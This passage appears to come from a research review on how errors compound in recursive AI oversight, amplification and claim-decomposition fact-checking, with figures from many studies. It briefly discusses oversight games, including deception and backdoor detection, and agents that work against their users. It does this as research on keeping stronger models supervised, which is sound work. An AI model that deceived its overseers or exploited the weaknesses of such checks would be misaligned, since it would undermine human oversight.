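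Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, uses measurements of one level of oversight to predict how often a chain of several levels would succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The paper first measures how performance in four oversight games varies with the general capability of the models playing them, whereas a flat test measures performance at a single capability level. From these measurements, it calculates how often a chain would succeed when the gap between the first overseer and the final system is 400 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger of two chess players would expect to score about 91%. The calculated success rates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame, and they fall further for stronger systems. These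 predictions are reliable only if later steps behave like the measured ones.

### Reliability amplification

Parents could also pass on less error by consulting several copies. Paul Christiano developed this idea in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. It uses several copies of an agent that usually behaves well to build one that fails less often. He distinguished it from capability amplification, which combines many fast, weak agents into a slower but stronger one. Without safeguards, capability amplification raises the error rate, and reliability amplification is a way to bring it back down.

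Christiano modelled an unreliable agent as a random draw. With probability 1 − ε the user gets an agent that behaves well on every input, and with probability ε one that works against the user. In his basic scheme, three agents drawn this way talk and then each propose an action. Each agent votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

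Suppose ε is 1%. At least two of the three agents are bad 0.03% of the time, in which case the scheme probably fails. Exactly one is bad 2.9% of the time. If the group picked a proposal at random in that case, the bad one would win a third of the time, and the failure rate would still be about 1%. If the two good agents always recognised each other's proposals as good, the failure rate would fall to about 0.03%. If they recognised them only some of the time, and the bad proposal won one time in six, it would be about 0.5%.

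In the ideal case, the error falls from ε to about 3ε², so the smaller ε is, the larger the fraction of the error removed. Capability amplification raises the error only by a constant factor, so alternating the two could reduce it overall. If each cycle takes a vote of three and then combines ten of the resulting decisions, a 1% error becomes 0.3% after one cycle and about 0.03% after two. But a 5% error becomes 7%, then 13%, then 39%. The break-even point is an error of about 3.5%.

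This complicates the straight-line rule, because transmission here depends on the error rate. In the same system, errors would grow in a test that began with a 5% error and shrink in one that began with 1%. Both results would be correct, but it would be a mistake to extend either to other error rates.

Christiano expected real agents to fall short of the ideal case. They might only reduce the error proportionally, such as by halving it each time. The scheme could still work, depending on how much capability the agents lose by spending time criticising each other instead of working on the task. Suppose capability amplification gains four units of capability and multiplies the error by ten, while each round of voting halves the error and uses up one unit. Undoing the tenfold increase takes a little over three rounds, so the system ends with slightly more capability than it started with. If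 each round used up two units, it would end with less.

All of this depends on the agents being able to agree on a good answer. In ordinary redundant computing, correct copies all produce the same result, so a majority is easy to find. But an open question may have many good answers. Christiano gave the example of 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy picking at random. If copies with good answers can't agree among themselves, nothing distinguishes the bad answer, and the error rate stays at 1% however many copies take part.

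A series of decisions is harder still. Three good agents may have three different plans, and choosing one agent's first step commits the group to that agent, because only it knows how the plan continues. If that agent fails later, the others can't take over. Christiano therefore wanted the agents to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. He assumed that the agents have similar abilities, since a bad agent that is much cleverer than the others could propose something whose flaws they can't see. Voting also fails on questions that most of the copies get wrong.

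He thought the overall condition quite plausible but far from certain. If reliability amplification worked badly, he thought cascading failures could well make it impossible to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones. He saw less need for reliability amplification in pure reinforcement learning, because an overseer that fails 1% of the time changes the expected reward by only 0.01, and the agent should still avoid very bad actions. The same effect partly protects claim-level rewards.

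*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models can recognise good answers. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, attempted 500 software repair tasks. A single attempt solved 67.0% of them, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. When models criticised and compared the eight attempts to select one, without access to the hidden tests, the selected attempts solved 76.4%. Selection recovered over three quarters of the possible gain over a single attempt.

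Recognition was weaker with another model, Qwen3.6-27B. When the judge compared a correct attempt with an incorrect one, it did only 4 percentage points better than chance, and selection recovered 24% of the possible gain. Access to the code repository raised its advantage to 9 points and the recovery to 40%. In some other settings, a judge with misleading preferences made the results worse than no selection. So the ability to recognise a good answer varies a lot and depends on what the judge can see. The judges also chose between finished solutions, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments mostly don't test how such choices add up over many steps.

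### Checks at every step

An alternative to voting is to check each answer before a parent uses it. Several theoretical papers from 2026 work out how accurate these checks would have to be.

In Aksu's version, a generator proposes an answer and a verifier accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the generator tries again. Let β be the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer and α the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The odds of an answer are its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong, and by Bayes' rule:

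odds after acceptance = odds before × β / α

Aksu calls such a check a verification gate. If a generator is right 55% of the time and a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, each gate multiplies the odds of a right answer by four. One gate raises the chance of a right answer to 83%, two to 95%, and five to 99.9%. Aksu estimates that reaching 99.9% by majority vote would take about 1,400 votes, because the generator is only slightly better than a coin flip.

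Aksu bounds a tree's failure rate by adding up the chances of failure at each question. If a tree has N questions and each goes wrong at most a fraction η of the time when its inputs are right, the whole tree fails at most Nη of the time. To keep the total failure rate below δ, it is enough to keep each question's error rate below δ / N. A tree of depth four with three parts per question has 121 questions, counting the leaves. For a total failure rate of 1%, each question can go wrong at most about 0.008% of the time, which requires seven of the gates described above.

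The number of gates grows slowly with the size of the tree. The ten-level tree discussed earlier, with about 1.1 billion days of thinking, has over nine million times as many questions, but the same calculation gives nineteen gates per question. The amount of rejected work rises faster. A verifier that rejects a fifth of right answers lets only 21% of them through seven gates and 1.4% through nineteen.

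A more serious difficulty is that the gates must make independent errors. Aksu shows that verifiers which all depend on the same evidence can't outperform the best decision based on that evidence, so each new gate has to use new evidence. Finding seven independent checks on whether a bridge collapsed in 1974 may be feasible, but it is hard to imagine nineteen for which of two transit designs is more useful. The calculation also assumes that the generator hasn't learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

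Flat claim checking supplies part of what this scheme needs, because hand-labelled claims can be used to estimate α and β at the leaves. But the result for trees requires an informative verifier at every level, including levels where the question calls for judgement. If a verifier at one of those levels accepts right and wrong answers equally often, its gates do not reduce error, however good the claim verifier is.

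*Maestro Order* (2026), a companion report, describes software that coordinates several models and has this requirement built into its planner. The planner proposes a split only if it is confident that the subproblems are independent or have a clear order, and that a verifier can check each one. Otherwise, one model attempts the whole task and a verifier checks the result. The software also checks the step that recombines the parts. This design is cautious, but it rules out many of the questions for which people proposed recursive amplification, because nobody has a reliable way to check the answers.

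Two other papers set similar budgets for chains, where each step builds on the one before. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a program that checks each intermediate result, keeps the first one that passes and stops if none passes within a fixed number of attempts. Guaranteeing a total failure rate of at most δ over N steps requires the share of wrong results among the accepted ones to be below:

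1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

For small δ, this is close to δ / N. If a 100-step chain may fail 5% of the time, at most about one accepted result in 2,000 can be wrong. Making more attempts reduces the risk that the chain stops early, but it doesn't help meet this limit, because a result that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first. Lowering the error rate among accepted results requires a better generator or a better check.

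Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that the budget doesn't require errors to be independent. In their model of reasoning over at most L steps, the total failure rate is at most L times the largest error rate at any step, even if each step's chance of failure depends on everything that came before. This helps with recursive amplification, where one mistake may well make others more likely. But the error rate has to stay low in the situations the system reaches, and a low average error rate on test questions doesn't guarantee that.

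The experiments by Liu and colleagues don't test their guarantee. They use pairs of mathematics problems in which the second can be solved without the answer to the first, so the experiments can't show how a wrong intermediate result affects work that depends on it.

All these budgets allow for the worst case, in which one error anywhere ruins the result. Meeting them is enough for reliability, but a system that can repair or ignore errors may be reliable with much looser ones. If s were known to be 0.4 at every level, a composition error of 0.6% would keep the total error at or below 1% at any depth, provided the leaf error was also no higher than 1%. The budget for the 121-question tree is about seventy times stricter. Aksu's conclusion that recursion stays reliable at any depth only with an informative verifier also assumes that every part must be right. Under rule B, the error levels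 off at 13.3% without any gates, which may be too high to be useful but isn't the collapse expected in the worst case.

### Errors in long reasoning without branches

The realistic alternative to a tree is often a single model that reasons at length, which can also make errors at every step, though people who worry about errors in trees sometimes compare them with a perfect answerer. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) make this reply to the worry about compounding in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, which studies models that call themselves on subtasks. They accept that a mistake in a subtask can corrupt the final answer, but point out that the same could happen in an equally long piece of unbranched reasoning. They add that each call starts with a fresh context and returns only its answer, so mistakes in its intermediate reasoning don't clutter the work of other calls.

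This protection is partial. If the returned answer is wrong, the parent receives it without the reasoning that might have exposed the mistake.

Keeping recursion shallow would limit the damage from compounding, but it would probably also limit which problems recursion can solve. Yang and colleagues prove that recursion with a fixed number of levels can solve only the problems that a single context could solve by repeatedly summarising its own work, given the same order of working space. Unlimited depth allows computations that take exponentially longer. Most theorists believe this difference is real. If so, deep recursion offers the most on problems that flat methods can't solve within the same space, and a flat test will not include those problems.

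Yang and colleagues compared the approaches on 4×4 Go positions by training three small models of the same size on the search steps of an exact solver. One wrote out the whole search in a single context, one kept a single context but erased finished work, and one used recursive calls. On positions like those in training, the recursive model reproduced the entire search correctly 91.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the model that wrote everything out and 71.0% for the one that erased finished work. In a separate test, they trained the models on shorter searches and tested them on longer ones. The recursive model was correct 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% and 5.6% for the other two.

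This gives the reply limited support, since unbranched reasoning did much worse on the longer searches. The recursive model also failed on most of them, perhaps partly because their length was unfamiliar. The solver supplied correct splits and an exact rule for combining the results, so the experiment gives no evidence about a parent that has to use judgement.

The same experiment shows why a correct top answer is weak evidence that the steps below it were correct. On positions like those in training, the model that wrote out the whole search named the right winner in 96.9% of its attempts, but in only 81.6% did it also give a valid proof. Yang and colleagues explain that with only two possible labels and a small board, a model can reach the right label through a shortcut or an invalid search. A researcher who checked only the top answer might conclude that transmission was low when wrong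 steps had happened to end at the right label.

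## Splitting errors and lost context within a single level

Claim-level training gives little information about composition error, because a score such as F / T isn't a verdict on the whole answer that could be right or wrong. Fact-checking research is more useful because its programs combine their checks of individual claims into a verdict that the whole text is supported or unsupported. If people have labelled the same texts, researchers can measure how often the combined verdict is wrong and compare that with the error rate of a model that reads each text whole.

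### How a split goes wrong

Suppose Helen Marsh's biography also contains the sentence "Marsh backed a steel design until the 1969 load tests, which persuaded her to recommend concrete." Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined cases where a program judged a text correctly as a whole but wrongly after splitting it. Most of the errors they describe could occur with this sentence.

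The extractor might omit the recommendation of concrete, so nobody checks it, or distort the sentence by writing that Marsh designed a concrete bridge. If it lists "she recommended concrete" as a claim, the search program can't identify "she". If it drops everything from "until" onwards, the remaining claim is true but gives the opposite of her final view. Even a list with both "Marsh backed a steel design" and "Marsh recommended concrete" omits the link to the load tests. If the tests had nothing to do with her change of mind, the biography is wrong even though every claim on the list is true.

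Hu and colleagues also count needless splitting as an error, because it produces repetitive or vague claims. Avoiding one error can lead to another. FActScore's splitting method is designed to produce single facts and tends to split too much, while VeriScore's method keeps only checkable claims and more often drops context.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) say that each claim in a good split should follow from the original sentence, make sense by itself, be checkable and be the right size for the verifier. Together, the claims should cover everything checkable in the sentence. Their extractor must identify relations such as cause and time order before it writes the claims. Nobody seems to know how to guarantee that a split meets these aims. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion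 in the work it covers under which splitting a claim preserves truth.

The damage from bad splits varies a lot. *VetScore* (2026) inspected 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions and found problems in 11 of the splits. Five slightly changed the meaning, three left a passage partly unsplit, two contained an unresolved reference and one produced uninformative claims. Correcting these splits by hand changed the combined score by an average of 0.07 for those 11 passages, or 0.006 over all 120.

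Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for splitting errors and redo the splits, with much larger effects. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50%. On ChatGPT's answers to general-knowledge questions, the corrections raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's splits but only from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's.

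How a program combines claim scores probably explains some of this contrast. Hu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the scores and call the text supported if the result is above 0.5. Suppose nine claims score 0.95 and a tenth scores 0.05 because its pronoun lost its referent. The ordinary average is 0.86, but the harmonic mean is 0.34, so the one damaged claim causes the whole text to be judged unsupported.

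*Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that yes/no subquestions made the model worse at verifying claims about numbers, mainly because some subquestions concerned side issues and drew its reasoning away from the central fact. Checking a claim through subquestions is closer to amplification than most claim checking is, since H also has to decide which subquestions matter.

### How finely to split

A verifier is usually more accurate on a short claim than on a long text, but each extra claim requires another search, which may return misleading material. Hu and colleagues express the trade-off like this:

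accuracy without splitting = A(whole) × (1 − r)

accuracy with splitting = A(parts) × (1 − D) × (1 − R)

A is the verifier's accuracy on the whole text or on the parts, r is the chance that one search misleads it, R is the chance that this happens over all the searches, and D is the chance that splitting the text introduces an error. For illustration, suppose r is 3%, R is 8% and D is 5%. Splitting then raises the accuracy of a weak verifier, with 60% accuracy on whole texts and 80% on parts, from 58% to 70%. It lowers the accuracy of a strong verifier, with 90% on whole texts and 93% on parts, from 87% to 81%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure D and R separately, so the formula explains their results but hasn't been tested in detail.

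Their balanced accuracy figures fit it fairly well. AlignScore is the weakest of the three verifiers and GPT-4o-mini the strongest.

| Text | Verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore's splits | FActScore's splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Short Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
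| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

*MiniCheck* (2024) had already reported almost no change for GPT-4 when it judged split claims, and mixed results for specialised checkers.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o split texts of one to nine sentences into a fixed number of claims. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

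Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, define the size of a claim more exactly:

atomicity = log₂(number of separate facts)

A claim with one fact has atomicity 0, one with two facts has 1 and one with four has 2. Fragments that convey almost nothing, such as the statement that a book exists, get −1. A verifier's confidence is the absolute difference between the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false", and it correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88). The best size for a claim depends on the verifier, since with retrieved evidence, confidence peaked at one fact for Llama-3-8B, at two for an older Llama model and at four for a small model trained for fact-checking.

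Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to split each claim in two again, with the change in confidence as its reward. The splitting can repeat, but only the final pieces receive verdicts, and the claim passes only if all of them do, so this is still a one-level check. On claims with two or four facts, confidence (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.07 higher on average than with four fixed splitting methods.

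The paper's abstract also reports an average accuracy gain of 0.12, but the detailed results show this gain only for claims written by PerplexityAI. Lu and colleagues call the gains on ChatGPT's claims negligible, but in their figures, accuracy on those claims was about 0.11 lower than with the fixed methods, averaged over both claim sizes and three ways of checking. On four-fact claims checked against retrieved passages, the new method was right 65% of the time, compared with 81% to 89% for the fixed methods, even though its confidence was the highest.

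A likely explanation is that every piece must pass, so more pieces mean more chances of a wrong rejection. On four-fact claims, several fixed methods have exactly the same accuracy, 83.5% for ChatGPT and 39.2% for PerplexityAI. They would get these scores by rejecting every claim if those were the percentages of false claims. A method that produces fewer pieces will reject less often, which raises accuracy when most claims are true and lowers it when most are false.

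When Magomere and colleagues retested Lu and colleagues' method, it produced about 1.7 pieces per text, compared with 23 for FActScore's. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts, was about 66% for both methods. It was 69.8% with VeriScore's splits and 71.8% with Magomere and colleagues' own trained extractor, which produced about eight claims per text. The retest kept the original verifier for Lu and colleagues' method but used a different one for the others, so differences from that method's score may not be due to the splits alone.

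### Judging a part without the whole

In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) measured how a model's accuracy changes when it judges parts of a claim without seeing the full claim. Their program divided each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, looked for a passage supporting each part, and combined the results. On 1,000 short claims from FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%.

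Dey and Collomosse then had the model compare the evidence with the full claim again and revise its verdict, which brought accuracy back to 78.7%. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 64.6% after splitting and rose to 84.5% after the second comparison. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where splitting had lowered accuracy, the second comparison recovered 53% of the loss. They blame the rigid categories rather than splitting in general, so ordinary claim extraction may well lose less accuracy.

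Their results also show a drawback of measuring composition by accuracy. On a dataset with several documents per claim, Llama-3.1-8B was right 67.4% of the time without splitting, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts cited evidence that established the claim, according to a separate checking model. With splitting, accuracy fell to 51.4%, while the share of "supported" verdicts with adequate evidence rose to 72.5%. Part of the accuracy lost to splitting may therefore have come from correct verdicts that cited inadequate evidence.

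### True claims that mislead together

Even with a perfect extractor and verifier, a text can contain only individually true claims and still be false as a whole. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked models to write biographies of people who share a name with somebody else. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of a man involved in American football.

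Chiang and Lee therefore grouped the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and checked each group against one person's Wikipedia page. Human annotators found support for 94.8% of the facts in Llama-2-13B's biographies when they could use any page, and for 78.4% when they had to check each group against one person's page. For ChatGPT, the share fell from 98.3% to 92.1%. The researchers chose ambiguous names and the models are old, so biographies that mix facts about different people are probably much rarer in ordinary use today.

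A summary can also mislead through the order of its events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, had GPT-4o-mini retell summaries of television episodes and books with the same events in a different order, so that they implied different causes. They measured how often a scoring method ranked a correct summary above a reordered one. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The same GPT-4o-mini did so 64.2% of the time when it read the whole summary, so splitting the summary into claims removed a signal that was already weak. A method that also checked the order of events did more than 8% better than earlier claim-by-claim methods.

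Neither repair would help with Marsh's biography. Its claims about the bridge are about the right person and in the right order, but they leave out the ship. Dey and Collomosse have a separate category for evidence that supports a claim only when some context is left out, and they don't expect their second reading to fix such cases. A verifier would have to work out what readers will infer and look for evidence about that. *SoK* acknowledges this as a limit of formal checking, since a claim can be logically sound and still lead readers to infer more than the evidence supports.

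### Wrong verdicts below and the verdict above

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) replaced correct subclaim verdicts with a model's predictions and measured the effect on the verdict for the full claim. Few studies measure how errors pass from subclaims to the full claim.

They used GPT-3.5 to split 399 complex rumours, posted on Twitter during five news events, into 1,169 subclaims. Annotators labelled each subclaim true, false or unverified, using news articles from within two days of the event, and marked the sentences that justified the label. They then had Qwen3-14B judge whether each whole rumour was true or false, excluding rumours that the original dataset lists as unverified.

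With matched evidence, Qwen received each subclaim with the sentences marked for it. With repeated evidence, it received all the evidence for the rumour after every subclaim. The labels were provided by annotators (gold), left out, or predicted by a model from the full evidence. That model was either Qwen itself or a graph neural network, a smaller model that links posts with articles. Judging the unsplit rumours gave a macro F1 of 0.564.

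| Subclaim labels | Matched evidence | Repeated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| None | 0.549 | 0.581 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 0.434 |
| Predicted by the graph network | 0.584 | 0.442 |

With gold labels and matched evidence, splitting claims raised macro F1 by a statistically significant 0.063. With repeated evidence, the gain was 0.023 and could be due to chance. Two other datasets had neither gold labels nor matched evidence. Splitting lowered macro F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on one and made no clear difference on the other. The benefit seems to depend on carefully matching the evidence, which people did by hand here.

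The gold-label runs also let us estimate composition error, because all the verdicts below the parent are right. Balanced accuracy with matched evidence was 65.6%, so the parent was wrong about 34% of the time, averaged over true and false rumours. That is far above the 8% assumed earlier for rule B. Some of the error may come from conflicting labels, since the verdicts on whole rumours came from the original dataset and those on subclaims from a short window of news. A fixed rule for combining the labels might also do better than Qwen, but Akhter and colleagues left that comparison for later work.

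When Qwen predicted the labels, it was right on 55% of the subclaims that annotators had marked true or false, a leaf error of about 45%. The parent's balanced accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points with matched evidence and by 17 points with repeated evidence, from 61.2% to 44.1%, which is worse than guessing. Dividing each fall by the leaf error gives a transmission of roughly 0.03 with matched evidence and 0.4 with repeated evidence. The same calculation for the graph network gives 0.1 with matched evidence and 0.3 with repeated evidence.

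These figures are rough because the gold-label runs used the full dataset, while the runs with predicted labels used a held-out part with about 55 true or false rumours, judging by the percentages in the paper. The small falls with matched evidence could therefore be chance. The large falls with repeated evidence are harder to attribute to chance, because the falls on the same held-out rumours were small when the evidence was matched.

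Akhter and colleagues report both sets of drops in macro F1 relative to the gold run with matched evidence, which makes the loss with repeated evidence look larger. For Qwen's labels, that loss is 0.193, but it is 0.154 when compared with the gold run that also used repeated evidence. Gold labels added only 0.006 with repeated evidence, which is odd given how much damage predicted labels did. If the model had made little use of the labels, wrong ones should have had little effect too.

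They also argue that a wrong "unverified" does less harm than a wrong "true" or "false". The graph network labeled 35% of subclaims "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen, and its labels did about as much harm as Qwen's even though fewer were right. The argument is plausible, but the graph network's results with matched evidence varied too much between runs to settle it.

### When the input is a verdict

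At the second level of a tree, a parent receives verdicts or short answers instead of articles, so the most effective repairs described above no longer work in the same way. Dey and Collomosse's second reading needs the evidence. In the matched condition, Qwen received a wrong label together with the sentences that contradicted it. A parent with only the label can't use those sentences to overrule it, so a transmission of 0.03 to 0.1 is probably too optimistic for the second level. Akhter and colleagues didn't test labels without evidence, which would have been the closest single-level equivalent.

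Some splitting errors should matter less at higher levels. If lower levels return complete statements, a parent will rarely receive an unresolved pronoun. Verdicts can also easily include some context. If each verdict on Dick Hanley named the Wikipedia page it relied on, a parent could detect that the facts came from two pages. If verdicts included the dates of events, a parent could check their order.

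But this only preserves context that someone thought to record. Suppose a tree is used to decide whether a city should inspect the other bridges that Marsh designed. One branch confirms that she was chief engineer of the Calder Bridge, and another confirms that it collapsed in 1974. The checker on the second branch may have read about the ship, but it was only asked whether the bridge collapsed, so "supported" is a correct and complete answer. A parent in a fixed checking tree then cannot learn about the ship. In amplification, H can ask why the bridge collapsed, if H thinks to. The models that combined verdicts in these flat experiments could not ask follow-up questions, so we cannot estimate from the results how often a parent would recover lost context by asking.

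## Experiments that compared trees of different depth

Some experiments go beyond a single split, and in the most recent ones a parent can ask follow-up questions. Results across these experiments are hard to compare because researchers count depth differently and usually change something else along with depth, such as how much text a judge sees or how many judgements each tree receives.

### Exact splits of algorithmic puzzles

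The deepest trees come from the first experiments on iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues trained a model, X, on five kinds of puzzle: applying a permutation many times, evaluating a chain of variable assignments, adding up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern, measuring the distance between two points in a network, and finding the label of an item's group. A short program replaced the person, H, and split every question correctly. A lookup answered the simplest questions, always correctly.

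In the permutation puzzle, a permutation sends each of 64 items to a new position, with no two items in the same one. To find where an item ends up after 40 applications, the program queries X for its position after 20, then for where that position leads after another 20. X learned to answer questions about 20 applications from questions about 10, and so on down to a single application, which the lookup handles. A question about 40 applications therefore depends on five levels of splitting, the most that any question in this puzzle needs.

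This parent behaves almost exactly like rule A. The program always combines right answers correctly, so its composition error is zero. If either of X's answers is wrong, the final answer is wrong unless a second mistake cancels the first, so transmission is about 2. Suppose X got questions about two or three applications wrong 1% of the time, and training neither added nor removed errors at the levels above. Answers about 32 or more applications would then be wrong about 15% of the time.

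X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Errors did pass upward, and accuracy fell slightly from one recursion depth to the next because the program needs several of X's answers to be right at once. Within a single puzzle, the format and the model stay the same at every level, so depth is a good explanation for this loss.

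The loss probably stayed small because mistakes at the lower levels were temporary. The lookup gave X perfect answers to start from, so X could become almost perfect on the easiest questions, which improved the answers it learned from one level up. Some of the programs also checked X's work. In the network puzzle, X suggests the first point on a route. At every level, the program runs a quick, exact test of whether that point is connected to the start, and if it isn't, the program returns a question mark instead of an answer.

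These experiments show that errors in learning don't have to grow out of control over five levels when the splits and the leaf answers are exact. They don't test fallible human decomposition, because the splits came from a program that couldn't overlook a consideration or weigh it badly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier splits that people would make. The program supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 example splits per puzzle, and the researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more.

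### One split against none on film reviews

Ought used fallible people both to build the trees and to judge them. It collected 2,722 judgements on claims about 51 film reviews and restricted most of its analysis to the 49 trees with at least four judgements for every step. Each claim came in three versions, which Ought calls depths 0, 1 and 2.

| Ought's depth | What each judge saw | Depth as counted here | Judgements | Accuracy |
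|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim without any evidence | 0 | 826 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The claim with quotations | 0 | 344 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Either one subclaim with quotations, or the claim with all its subclaims | 1 | 1,552 | 0.69 |

Ought compared unsplit claims with claims split once, as most research on claim verification does, though a few claim verifiers split more than once. Ought never split the subclaims further, and the judge of the main claim never received verdicts on them.

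Ought used a weakest-link rule, under which the whole tree fails if any step is invalid. To assess each step, it took a chosen percentile of the probabilities that judges gave that step and compared it with a threshold. For the trees with subclaims, the 1st percentile, which is close to the most sceptical judge's probability, had to exceed 23%. For the claims with quotations alone, the 30th percentile had to exceed 69%. Ought chose these settings separately for each version after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%.

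The accuracies of 0.65 and 0.69 correspond to 33 correct verdicts out of 51 and 34 out of 49. Ought says the data don't show whether the two versions differ. The results depend heavily on the settings. When Ought used the median judgement and a threshold of 75% instead, accuracy dropped to 0.55, barely better than rejecting every claim.

Several other things changed along with the split. A tree with subclaims received about 32 judgements on average, compared with seven for a claim with quotations alone. The judge of its main claim could read up to 400 characters of subclaims, while a judge in the simpler version could read only 200 characters of quotations. Ought's own staff wrote the claims, with instructions to choose ones that suited the larger trees. These differences should mostly have favoured the larger trees, so the small gap is a somewhat disappointing result for splitting. With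 so few trees, though, the gap could easily be due to chance rather than to depth or the number of judgements.

Ought studied the mistakes made under a third setting, in which the larger trees accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine wrong acceptances, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that it was spreading. All three could be true even if the claim was false, and the reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and a quotation can't show that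 something is missing.

This is a composition error, because the mistake is in the step from the subclaims to the claim. The misleading quotations about the "high-school" activists instead caused an error at the leaves. In the typical case Ought describes, a quotation makes a claim look more than 60% likely when it would look less than 10% likely given the full review. A rebuttal could quote only 200 of the review's roughly 5,000 characters. Both kinds of error appeared with a single split, and another level would have added more steps where they could occur.

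Ought hoped that deeper trees would help with the twelve wrongly rejected claims, half of which had evidence too indirect to fit in a small tree. But mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the rejections. A larger tree has more steps where an expert can make a mistake, and under a weakest-link rule one bad step can sink the whole claim. Adding levels could therefore cause new wrong rejections while preventing others.

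### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried a deeper tree on ordinary language. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens (perhaps 1,500 words) at once. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, merged these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, then merged the results in groups of up to eight, and continued until a single summary covered the book. This usually took three levels of composition, so the trees have a depth of three as counted here. At each step the model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so it knew roughly what had happened so far.

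People wrote and compared summaries to train the model. At the higher levels, they judged a summary only against the summaries it came from, which saved a lot of time because reading a whole book took more than 12 hours. For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but its average score was well below that of human-written summaries.

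Ratings of whole-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings on any of the separate tasks. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, because the whole-book rating reflects the errors from every level. They also write that errors at lower levels "compound at each composition task", though they did not measure how much the errors grew from one level to the next.

The drop in ratings doesn't by itself show that errors compound, because the standard for judging the summaries also changed. Someone who has only the lower-level summaries, and hasn't read the book, can't tell that they omit the main plot. The comparison is still useful because one of the separate tasks is the last merge, which produces the whole-book summary. People rated that step higher when they judged it against its input than when they judged it against the book. The difference includes whatever the lower levels lost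 or got wrong, along with any differences in the books and raters between the two comparisons. Testing whether the loss grew with each level would have required people who knew the book to rate the summaries at every level.

Wu and colleagues used an automatic test that came closer to comparing levels. They gave a separate model questions about a story, along with either the final summary or the set of summaries one level below. On a 0-to-100 scale of word overlap with the correct answers, the model scored 21.0 with the lower-level summaries and 18.5 with the final one, so the last merge removed some useful information. But the final summary is also much shorter, and any text that short would have to leave things out, whether or not a tree produced it.

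Wu and colleagues also tried including the question at every step and telling the model to answer it or else summarise the relevant information. In a sample of 100 questions, which they graded themselves, the answers at the top of the tree were correct for 29. They judged that 10 could be answered correctly from ordinary summaries. The number of levels was the same, so the prompt accounts for the difference, and much of what the ordinary summaries lacked was missing because no one had asked for it. The checker who confirmed that the Calder Bridge had collapsed left out the ship for the same reason.

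Other losses came from cutting the text into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. This mistake happens at a leaf, before any merging, but a parent that receives only summaries can't check it against the chapter. Information can also disappear without any step being wrong. A novel may develop resentment as a main theme through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary.

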